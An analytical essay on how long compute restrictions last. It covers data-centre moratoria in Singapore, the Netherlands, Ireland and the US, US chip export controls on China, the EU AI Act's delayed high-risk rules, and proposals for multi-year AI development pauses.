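Some governments have stopped companies from building data centres, and the United States has stopped chip makers from selling their best products to China. Local and national authorities wanted to protect power grids, water and land, and Washington wanted to keep advanced hardware from China's armed forces. Preventing an AI catastrophe was not the main aim of either restriction, but they are the closest existing measures to compute caps. Some have lasted for years, while the AI companies' own training pauses lasted for weeks.

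### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

In 2019 Singapore's government told the industry it was pausing the growth of data centres. The country's Economic Development Board cites their heavy use of land, water and energy. The sector was on course to take a double-digit share of national power capacity, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme*. Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reports that companies couldn't start new sites but did complete some existing projects and expansions.

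The pause ended in 2022, when the government began to ration new capacity instead. IMDA's *Launch of pilot Data Centre Call for Application* (2022) announced a competition for permits. Only sites meeting strict energy-efficiency criteria could win, according to Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022). Analysts had expected at most three winners and 60 megawatts (MW) in total. In July 2023 the government chose four operators for about 80 MW and promised more capacity for AI, according to EDB (2023). A second round offered 200 MW, with more available to operators using green energy, Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* reports.

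Meanwhile, global technology firms looked to build data centres in places such as Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore announces data center capacity allocation call* (2026) attributes this to Singapore's scarce land and its strict planning and environmental rules. Singapore was also the second most expensive place in the world to build a data centre in 2025, at $14.53 per watt, so some of that construction would probably have gone to Malaysia even without a moratorium.

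Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer banned new data centres on 12 July 2019, to the industry's surprise. Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020) explain that the region had very little spare electricity for more data centres and that expanding the grid would be slow and expensive. Data centres had also contributed to several power failures in the summer of 2018, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Amsterdam's data centre industry resumes activity*. Marja Ruigrok, Haarlemmermeer's alderman for the economy, recalls in Amsterdam Economic Board's *With a straight back to the data center policy in Haarlemmermeer* that businesses thought the ban ridiculous, but the municipality was short of space.

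The ban had wide exemptions. The Dutch Data Center Association told members in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* that it did not affect pending permits, that new projects could still go ahead if they reused their heat and saved energy, and that nearby towns such as Almere and Diemen remained open. The ban was due to end in July 2020, and the municipalities lifted it after about a year. They replaced it with power limits up to 2030 and confined growth to named areas. Amsterdam allowed 670 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly the same as megawatts) and Haarlemmermeer 750, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area*. Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* gives 550 MVA for Haarlemmermeer, apparently because it leaves out sites that already had permits.

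Under the two budgets, the sector could grow by 137 MVA a year at the expected average rates. However, Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reports that the council effectively extended the suspension in the city centre for another five years. DatacenterDynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* reports that nearly five years after the ban began, Amsterdam was still Europe's third-largest data-centre market but was about to lose that place to Paris.

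The Dutch government then limited the largest sites, known as hyperscale data centres, nationwide. In 2022 an interim decision required local authorities to put applications for them on hold (DLA Piper, 2022). The permanent rules that followed exempt hyperscale sites that already existed or had permission, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market*.

In November 2021 Ireland's regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if that was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the result as a de facto moratorium, although the regulator's stated position was that a moratorium would be inappropriate. Data centres used about half of metered electricity in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing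 the digital bargain*. The CRU reports that their share of national electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 21 per cent in 2023.

The restriction lasted about four years, and Irish data centres kept growing throughout because companies already held contracts for grid connections. The grid operator forecasts that those contracts alone will raise data centres' electricity consumption from 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 14.6 in 2034, or about 5 per cent a year.

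In December 2025 the regulator replaced the 2021 direction with conditions. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that new data centres must have power plants or batteries, on site or nearby, that match their own demand. Larger ones must also bring new renewable generation equal to at least 80 per cent of their annual electricity use, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). These conditions are expensive to meet, but developers who can afford them can now build.

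The authorities had paused construction to gain time to write a policy, and they wrote one, so none of these endings looks much like erosion. But all of the moratoria would have failed as compute caps, because the total amount of computing kept rising, either at sites with older permits or elsewhere.

### The American moratoria

US towns and counties adopted the same measure much faster. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counted more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, the vast majority from the first half of 2026. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed one by 7 October. The two counts may use different definitions, so some of the increase may not be real. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that local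 governments in California alone passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and late October.

Most local moratoria are short. Marshalltown in Iowa chose four months, and the Memphis council tied 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium before passing one of 135 days by 7 votes to 5. But councils can renew them. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Edmond in Oklahoma voted 5–0 on 9 November to extend its moratorium to the end of June 2027. Voters seem to approve. They favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided in 2026 by the day after the November midterms.

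The moratoria have stopped very little construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre building, checked each project and found about 21 gigawatts (GW) planned in areas with moratoria. It expects delays to three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The others already had their permits, stood on land the ban didn't cover, or wouldn't need the blocked approval until after the ban expired. These figures exclude Texas, and the firm's September estimate of delayed capacity was lower, at 1.5 GW. Even so, 2.3 GW is about 6 per cent of the 38 GW that the firm expects to come online in 2027.

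The restrictions are also in the wrong places to stop much construction. Tilton (2026) reports in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones. Boise's city council banned "mega data centers" in November, although nobody had applied to build one there. A council can keep such a ban for years because it costs the city almost nothing.

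State governments can do more. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium, pausing state environmental permits for hyperscale data centres for up to a year. She used an executive order although the legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Hochul wanted time to write rules protecting electricity customers and the environment, and to create a framework for developers to invest in the places that host them (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). Oregon has frozen air and water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027.

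Texas mattered most because it accounts for close to 30 per cent of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections for data centres during an audit (Associated Press, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as one of several escalating steps before the November election. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), SemiAnalysis's report on the elections, called a prolonged Texas freeze the biggest risk to its forecast of US construction.

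Some permitting continued during the freeze on environmental permits, which ended quickly. Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* that two nonprofits counted 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the weeks after the order, including at least six approvals for stormwater permits, which builders need before clearing land. The agency replied that it was complying and had suspended those permits, according to Foxhall (2026) in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. The public might never have learned of the permitting if the nonprofits had not read the state's permit records.

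The agency resumed reviewing permits two weeks after Abbott lost the election on 3 November, ending a pause of eight weeks. By then the grid operator had finished its audit, and regulators quickly approved a major permit for SpaceX, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). Since the audit was the stated reason for the pause, this counts as a justified ending, although the timing suggests the election mattered too. The resumption may be brief, because Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, has promised a new moratorium after she takes office in January. She said during the campaign that she would keep one until the legislature gave communities a say, protected household bills and ended the industry's tax breaks.

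Several groups gain if the moratoria continue. People living nearby avoid the noise and the demands on their water, and may avoid higher electricity bills. Politicians of both parties gain votes. Barkin and colleagues found that 9 of the 20 main candidates for governor in ten important states wanted a pause on new construction, and these nine were split about evenly between the parties. The other 11 wanted conditions on construction. Companies that already own data centres in an area with a moratorium should also gain, since competitors cannot build there.

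### Chip controls on China

Export controls limit access to the chips used in data centres. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded set thresholds for both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Since then the department has tightened the rules twice and loosened them twice. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, adapted its products each time.

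| Date | Change in the rules | What Nvidia did or lost |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest chips, including the A100 and H100 | Sold the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly |
| October 2023 | The department drops the data-exchange test, so the A800 and H800 need licences too | Designed the much slower H20 |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Wrote off $4.5 billion |
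| July–August 2025 | Licences granted for the H20, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Sold very few |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, with a 25 per cent charge | Had no revenue from it by late February |

The A800 and H800 were legal substitutes that made much of the first rule ineffective for a year. They computed as fast as the banned chips, and developers could work around the slower connections between chips. The H20 was substantially worse for training, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

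The H20 ban cost Nvidia so much that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to the White House. Nvidia told investors that, besides the write-off, it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Huang met President Trump in July 2025, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant export licences. Officials said the change was part of a trade deal over rare earths, and that selling China a weaker chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

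In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales in return for the licences. This unusual arrangement gave the authority that enforced the limit a financial interest in relaxing it. It was also legally doubtful, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the government instead imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

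The H200 is roughly six times as fast as the H20, so this was the larger concession. The January 2026 rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, bars sales to military users, requires that American customers not go short, and limits China to at most half as many chips as Nvidia sells in the United States. This cap is weak because it rises automatically with American demand.

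Trump had called the H20 obsolete, which is at least an argument that selling it had become less dangerous. No similar argument applied to the H200. Neither decision to allow sales followed a published test of whether the danger had fallen, so both seem to have eroded the controls by formally loosening them in response to lost sales and trade negotiations.

China's government then limited the effect of the loosening by discouraging its companies from buying the chips, because it wanted them to use Chinese ones, chiefly Huawei's. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter in which the ban began, but only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, after the ban had ended. Lifting a restriction doesn't necessarily bring customers back once it has given a rival a reason to build its own supply. Export controls were still in force in September 2026, when Amodei called for keeping them.

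### Smuggling and rented chips

Chips are small and valuable, which makes them easy to smuggle. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. In December 2025 US prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of such chips.

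A company can also use a banned chip without importing it. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives full of training data and used about 300 rented servers there to build an AI model. This was probably legal, since the export rules have not traditionally covered renting chips over the internet or in another country. Renting involves no shipment for customs to count, so its volume is even harder to estimate than that of smuggling.

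Singapore paused data-centre construction in 2019, which helped to push data centres across the border into Malaysia. Some of the resulting industry rented computing power to Chinese companies, so Singapore's pause made chip export controls easier to evade.

In 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration also cancelled a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Malaysia. Critics thought the rule would alienate friendly governments and be very hard to administer. But it was the main attempt to stop buyers from getting around export controls through third countries.

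### Whether the chip controls still bind

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent and the controls had spurred Chinese competitors to develop faster. Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake, but part of his argument has independent support. Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones since the controls began, and even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who supports the controls, regards the American lead as short.

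Supporters reply that China would be further ahead without export controls. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Smuggling also supports their argument, because buyers wouldn't pay smugglers, or fly hard drives to Malaysia, if they could get equally good chips legally at home.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Chip controls mostly limit how much computing power China has, and so how many large experiments its companies can run and how many customers they can serve. The quality of the best model also depends on algorithms and data, which the controls don't restrict. The controls probably still limit China's computing power, though less than the 2023 rule was meant to. They have not given the United States a long lead over China, which would matter a good deal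 to anyone hoping that the United States could pause on its own while China caught up slowly.

### Why the cost of a cap grows

Limits on hardware are attractive because they need few inspections. A large data centre needs a building permit and a power connection, so officials can enforce a moratorium by withholding either one. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories. A compute cap under a treaty would take more work, because inspectors would also have to track chips that companies had already installed.

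The drawback is that the cost grows with demand, and faster than demand does. Suppose companies want 100 units of computing and a fixed cap allows 80. If demand grows by 20 per cent a year, then after three years they want about 173 units:

unmet demand at the start = 100 − 80 = 20

unmet demand after three years = 173 − 80 = 93

Demand has risen by 73 per cent, but unmet demand has more than quadrupled. If the cap had risen by 15 units a year, to 125, unmet demand would have reached only 48. This may be why Singapore and Amsterdam moved from bans to quotas that let the sector grow. A growing quota is easier to sustain, but it only paces the sector's growth and would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

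The unmet demand mostly affects chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers. These companies are few, know to the nearest billion what the cap costs them, and can afford lobbyists. This puts an authority in a worse position than New Zealand's government was in when it kept its border closed, because the costs of that closure fell mainly on scattered people with little influence.

### Supporters nearby and supporters far away

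Whether a cap on computing power lasts depends largely on whether its supporters notice how it benefits them. People who oppose a data centre would live beside it and hear its cooling fans, and they vote for the council that decides. Many of the customers who lose out live in other states. Local moratoria have spread quickly under these conditions, and councils find them easy to renew.

Chip controls protect people across the whole country, who can't tell whether the controls have made them safer, while Nvidia could see its loss in every quarterly report. That imbalance makes it unsurprising that the president loosened the controls twice in six months. Their survival for over four years is more surprising, though they do have organised supporters, including security officials, members of Congress wary of China, and AI developers such as Anthropic that compete with Chinese companies. A cap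 that also applied to American developers would lose some of those supporters and gain powerful new opponents.

A compute cap meant to prevent a catastrophe would have even more widely spread beneficiaries, many of them in other countries or not yet born. Its advocates could look for allies among the many residents who opposed data centres in 2026, but the two groups want different things. A family in Boise gets what it wants if the data centre is built in another state, and a family near Dublin may be content if the data centre has its own power plant. In both cases the developer still gets its computing power and goes ahead with the training run.

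## The European Union's postponed rules for high-risk AI

On 24 July 2026, the European Union published a law postponing its main rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, nine days before they were due to apply. No company had yet paid a fine or lost a sale because of the rules. They are part of the AI Act, which also has rules for the makers of general-purpose AI models, and those kept their dates. Both sets of rules let companies build and sell AI on certain conditions, so neither is a pause. But they are useful to compare because the same legislators passed them together.

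### Many firms and a few

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Its longest set of rules covers high-risk systems, whose mistakes could seriously harm someone. Some are standalone, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Others are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. A company selling a high-risk system must control the quality of its data, keep records, let people oversee the system, and check that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

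While negotiating the Act, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added the rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Thousands of providers, plus the firms that use the systems | A small number of developers |
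| Main supervisor | National authorities in 27 countries | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Guide to compliance | Technical standards, mostly unfinished | A code of practice |
| Original dates | August 2026 (stand-alone), August 2027 (in products) | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Dates now | December 2027, August 2028 | Unchanged |

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) suggests that up to 7,425 companies provide high-risk systems. This is a rough guess, based on the assumptions that a third of the firms using AI also develop it and that a tenth of those developers make high-risk systems.

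### From missing standards to a new date

The high-risk rules rely on harmonised standards, which turn broad requirements into technical steps. If a company follows them, the law presumes that it complies, and in some cases it can assess its own system instead of paying an outside body. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for the standards in May 2023. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many national governments also failed to name their supervisory authorities on time.

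Opponents of the rules already had an economic argument. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported that heavy regulation could make EU companies less competitive than foreign ones. According to Niestadt's briefing for Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Draghi wanted simpler laws, with special consideration for small and medium-sized companies.

In June 2025, Poland suggested pausing the rules and the Czech Republic asked for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission said that month that it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance weren't ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

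On 3 July the heads of 46 European companies and associations published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The signatories included Siemens, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, and they wanted to postpone both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models (Euronews, 2025). Until then, most of the lobbying against the Act had come from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The Commission declined to offer a general grace period at that stage (Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*).

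Four months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying only the high-risk rules, as part of its "digital omnibus" package. The rules for stand-alone systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The rules for products would start 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called the amendments "technical in nature" and included no impact assessment.

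Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026), Parliament's committees thought tying the start to the Commission's decision created unacceptable uncertainty, and they approved their version by 101 votes to 9. Fixed dates also meant that slow work on the standards could not by itself delay the rules. But legislators chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, which ruled out an earlier start.

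The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of talks (Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Under the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that has lawfully sold one unit before the rules start can keep selling the same model under this exemption. The 16-month delay also postpones that cut-off. A hiring system launched in 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but may now never have to.

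### Costs and savings

In 2021 the Commission estimated that complying with the high-risk rules would cost a company at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It estimated that all providers together would pay at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus around €100 million for verification.

These figures assume that standards exist. To find out what would happen without them, the Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. It received 44 responses, and the published percentages imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered this question. A fifth of them expected their costs to rise by more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent a rise of 20 to 50 per cent. The other 40 per cent gave no figure. The Commission reports an average of 34 per cent, which matches this calculation:

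0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 = 34

The average of 34 per cent uses the middle of each range, 80 per cent for the top group and apparently zero for the companies that gave no figure. Applying that average to the total of €200 million to €600 million gives the official saving from the delay, €68 million to €204 million a year. Leaving out the companies that gave no figure would raise the average to 57 per cent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year.

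The estimate's larger omission is that it subtracts nothing for the protection people would lose. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus* calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argues that other effects could outweigh the savings.

Even the highest of these figures is much smaller than what the chip controls cost Nvidia, so a restriction evidently doesn't need to be very expensive for an authority to loosen it.

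The largest saving the Commission expected from the proposal came from dropping companies' duty to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, which had applied since February 2025. The Commission estimated that this would save companies about €223 million a year, more than the delay would and over half of the proposal's total savings. Legislators kept a weaker version of the duty, under which companies must support their staff's learning but needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

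### Why the general-purpose rules kept their dates

The new law left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). Italy had to use privacy law when it acted against ChatGPT in 2023, before these powers existed.

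Timing is part of the explanation. The business leaders published their letter a month before the duties on general-purpose models began, and the EU later took eight months to amend the Act, so it could hardly have stopped the duties in time. They had applied for more than three months when the Commission made its proposal. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because legislators could still have postponed the fines due in August 2026, and they did weaken the training duty after it had taken effect.

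The official reason for treating the two parts differently is readiness, and it has considerable merit. The high-risk rules lacked standards and, in many countries, a supervisor. But the general-purpose rules weren't ready either. The Commission hadn't published the code of practice for general-purpose models when the business leaders wrote their letter, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for these models. It used the code instead, although following the code doesn't give a company the same legal presumption of compliance.

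The number of companies covered probably explains much of the difference in readiness. The Commission could organise one code for a handful of developers and supervise them from one office, while standards for high-risk AI have to suit banks, employers and makers of medical devices, and each of the 27 countries has to find scarce experts to enforce them. When a rule covers thousands of firms, authorities have more to prepare before it takes effect, and each delay in that work becomes an argument for postponing the rule.

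It also creates more opponents. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks welcomed the delay. Chip controls met formidable opposition from just a few rich companies, but Nvidia stood to lose billions, while the duties on general-purpose models let developers keep selling. Most of the leading developers are also American, so European politicians had less reason to protect them than to protect Siemens or their own banks.

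American pressure is a poor explanation for the postponement. US Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February 2025, and American companies lobbied hard. But if Brussels had mainly been giving in to Washington, it would probably have loosened the rules that apply most directly to American developers. Instead, the new law gave the AI Office wider powers over AI systems built on general-purpose models, including sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. American pressure may have made legislators keener on deregulation in general, but there is little evidence that it determined which rules they postponed.

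The visibility of the harm better explains a different part of the law. After a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, less than seven months after the deal. A person whose picture circulates online knows about the harm, whereas a job applicant rejected by biased software will probably never find out about the bias. But the risks from general-purpose models were also mostly hard to see when legislators made the deal, so visibility doesn't explain why they didn't postpone the rules for those models.

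### The case for waiting and the case against

Defenders of the delay argue that an authority should explain how to comply with a rule before enforcing it. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), which advocates for European AI start-ups, warned that even if the standards arrived in the first half of 2026, companies would have only a couple of months to apply them. Small companies would have struggled most, because they have few lawyers to interpret vague requirements. A company that needed an outside assessment might also have found no approved assessor in its own country. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, called the longer timeline reasonable.

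The missing standards were a good reason for some delay, but not for exempting systems launched during the extra 16 months for as long as their design stays the same. The new law also lists late guidance among the reasons for the delay, though the Commission itself was responsible for some of that guidance. The danger from high-risk AI hadn't fallen by any test, so the changes were a formal loosening, though part of it had a sound practical reason.

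The standards may not help everyone who waits for them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that makers of AI agents will still face risks that the standards don't cover, so for them the delay "helps in form but not in substance". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU postponed the rules without fixing this.

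Consumer groups, other campaigners and some standards bodies told the Commission that delaying the rules could discourage firms from investing in compliance. Companies that prepared early for the original August 2026 deadline spent money sooner than they had to, while those that waited lost nothing.

An invented example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a firm plans to launch a hiring system in January 2028. It can prepare now for €10,000, or wait and pay a third more for a rushed job if the rules start on time. If the EU postpones them again, the firm's system will be on the market before they start, and the firm will pay nothing. With p as the chance of another long delay, the expected cost of waiting is

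(1 − p) × €13,333

which is less than €10,000 whenever p is above 25 per cent. This leaves out fines and the value of a safer product, both of which favour preparing. But after one postponement so close to the deadline, a manager could easily put the chance of another above a quarter. And the more firms that wait, the more of them will be unready in late 2027 and asking for more time.

Delays to the standards could lead to the same request. The Commission originally planned to give companies six months between the release of tools such as these standards and the start of the rules for stand-alone systems. To leave six months before the rules start on 2 December 2027, the standards would have to be ready by early June 2027. European telecoms companies wanted a year, which would have required the standards by early December 2026. By late October 2026 the standards organisations had published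 one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

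## Proposals for a pause lasting years

The training pauses tried so far have lasted weeks, and the limits on chips and data centres were not designed to stop progress in AI. Two research groups have worked out what a pause lasting years would require. The AI Futures Project has published both a scenario in which the United States and China pause together and a set of milder rules that the US government could impose alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty.

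### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do, a course it calls Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the deal begins with a halt to all new training while governments negotiate. Training resumes once companies have to publish their algorithms. From then until 2035, companies may train stronger models up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. Plan A therefore mostly paces training in its first six years, and the long pause comes afterwards.

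Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments could trust each other. They would take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

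The plan relies on economic growth to maintain public support. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Semafor. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, although only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The government would share the proceeds through a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation.

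If that forecast is right, most voters would get richer every year under the restriction, and its cost to them would hardly grow. But no large economy has ever grown that fast. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, guesses 30 to 60 per cent a year, which would still be extraordinary. If AI at the level of human experts added only a few per cent a year, there would be little money to pay the dividend. A government tempted to leave the deal would also compare its growth under the deal with what it expected to gain by racing, so it might leave even if it was growing fast.

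The plan has a time limit because it assumes the deal will eventually fail. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The two governments should therefore get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two. This is more realistic than assuming a pause can last as long as researchers need, but it means alignment research has to succeed within that time.

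If the deal collapsed, the world could also be worse off than if there had never been a deal. Chips would pile up during the pause (some people call this stockpile "dry tinder"), and companies could use them all to race to superintelligence once the pause ended. *Plan A by AI 2040* proposes letting each country destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down. It also argues that researchers would know more about alignment by then, which would offset some of the danger from a faster race.

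Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that easily destroyed data centres would keep the peace. The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which he says treats these countries as convenient locations instead of governments with interests of their own. Taiwan, the Netherlands and others in the chip supply chain would demand exemptions and security guarantees. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to monitor and destroy chips but includes no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree again each time they raised the ceiling.

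### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict training much more tightly and for longer. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Developers had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by 2025. DeepSeek, for example, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, but they would have no stronger ones to replace them.

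Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small firms as well as large laboratories.

The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Its drafters dislike this but argue that the limits on chips would otherwise stop working, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a job that takes 16 chips today would take

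16 / 3^2.5 ≈ 1 chip

after two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to check through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

The drafters rely on enforcement to sustain the treaty, starting with export controls and sanctions and going as far as disrupting another country's AI project. They offer participants security and access to AI infrastructure, but nothing on the scale of Plan A's dividend. The treaty therefore depends much more than Plan A does on governments remaining afraid of superintelligence. The drafters concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign, and they suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political will grows.

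The proposals leave open the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Suggested conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus on how to align superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it. These are sensible aims, but none is quantified. The White House's 2020 criteria for lifting COVID-19 restrictions were much more specific, and governors could still usually find an indicator to support the decision they preferred.

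### Reserving computing power for customers

Rodriguez and Cox report that an agreement with China could take years, and that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways to do this. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The government could instead reserve 70 per cent of that computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, or ban companies from using any model less than nine months old to help with AI research. The most ambitious option is a limit on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors.

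The 70 per cent rule interests us most here because it builds compensation into the restriction. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory at full speed uses 45 per cent of its computing power for customers. Under the rule it would have

70 / 45 = 1.56

times as much computing power to sell. Prices would fall if every laboratory had more to sell at once, and customers might pay less for ageing models. But the companies would keep earning, and they would spend less on research. They would have much less reason to fight the rule than Anthropic had to fight the ban on Fable 5, which left it with a finished model it couldn't sell.

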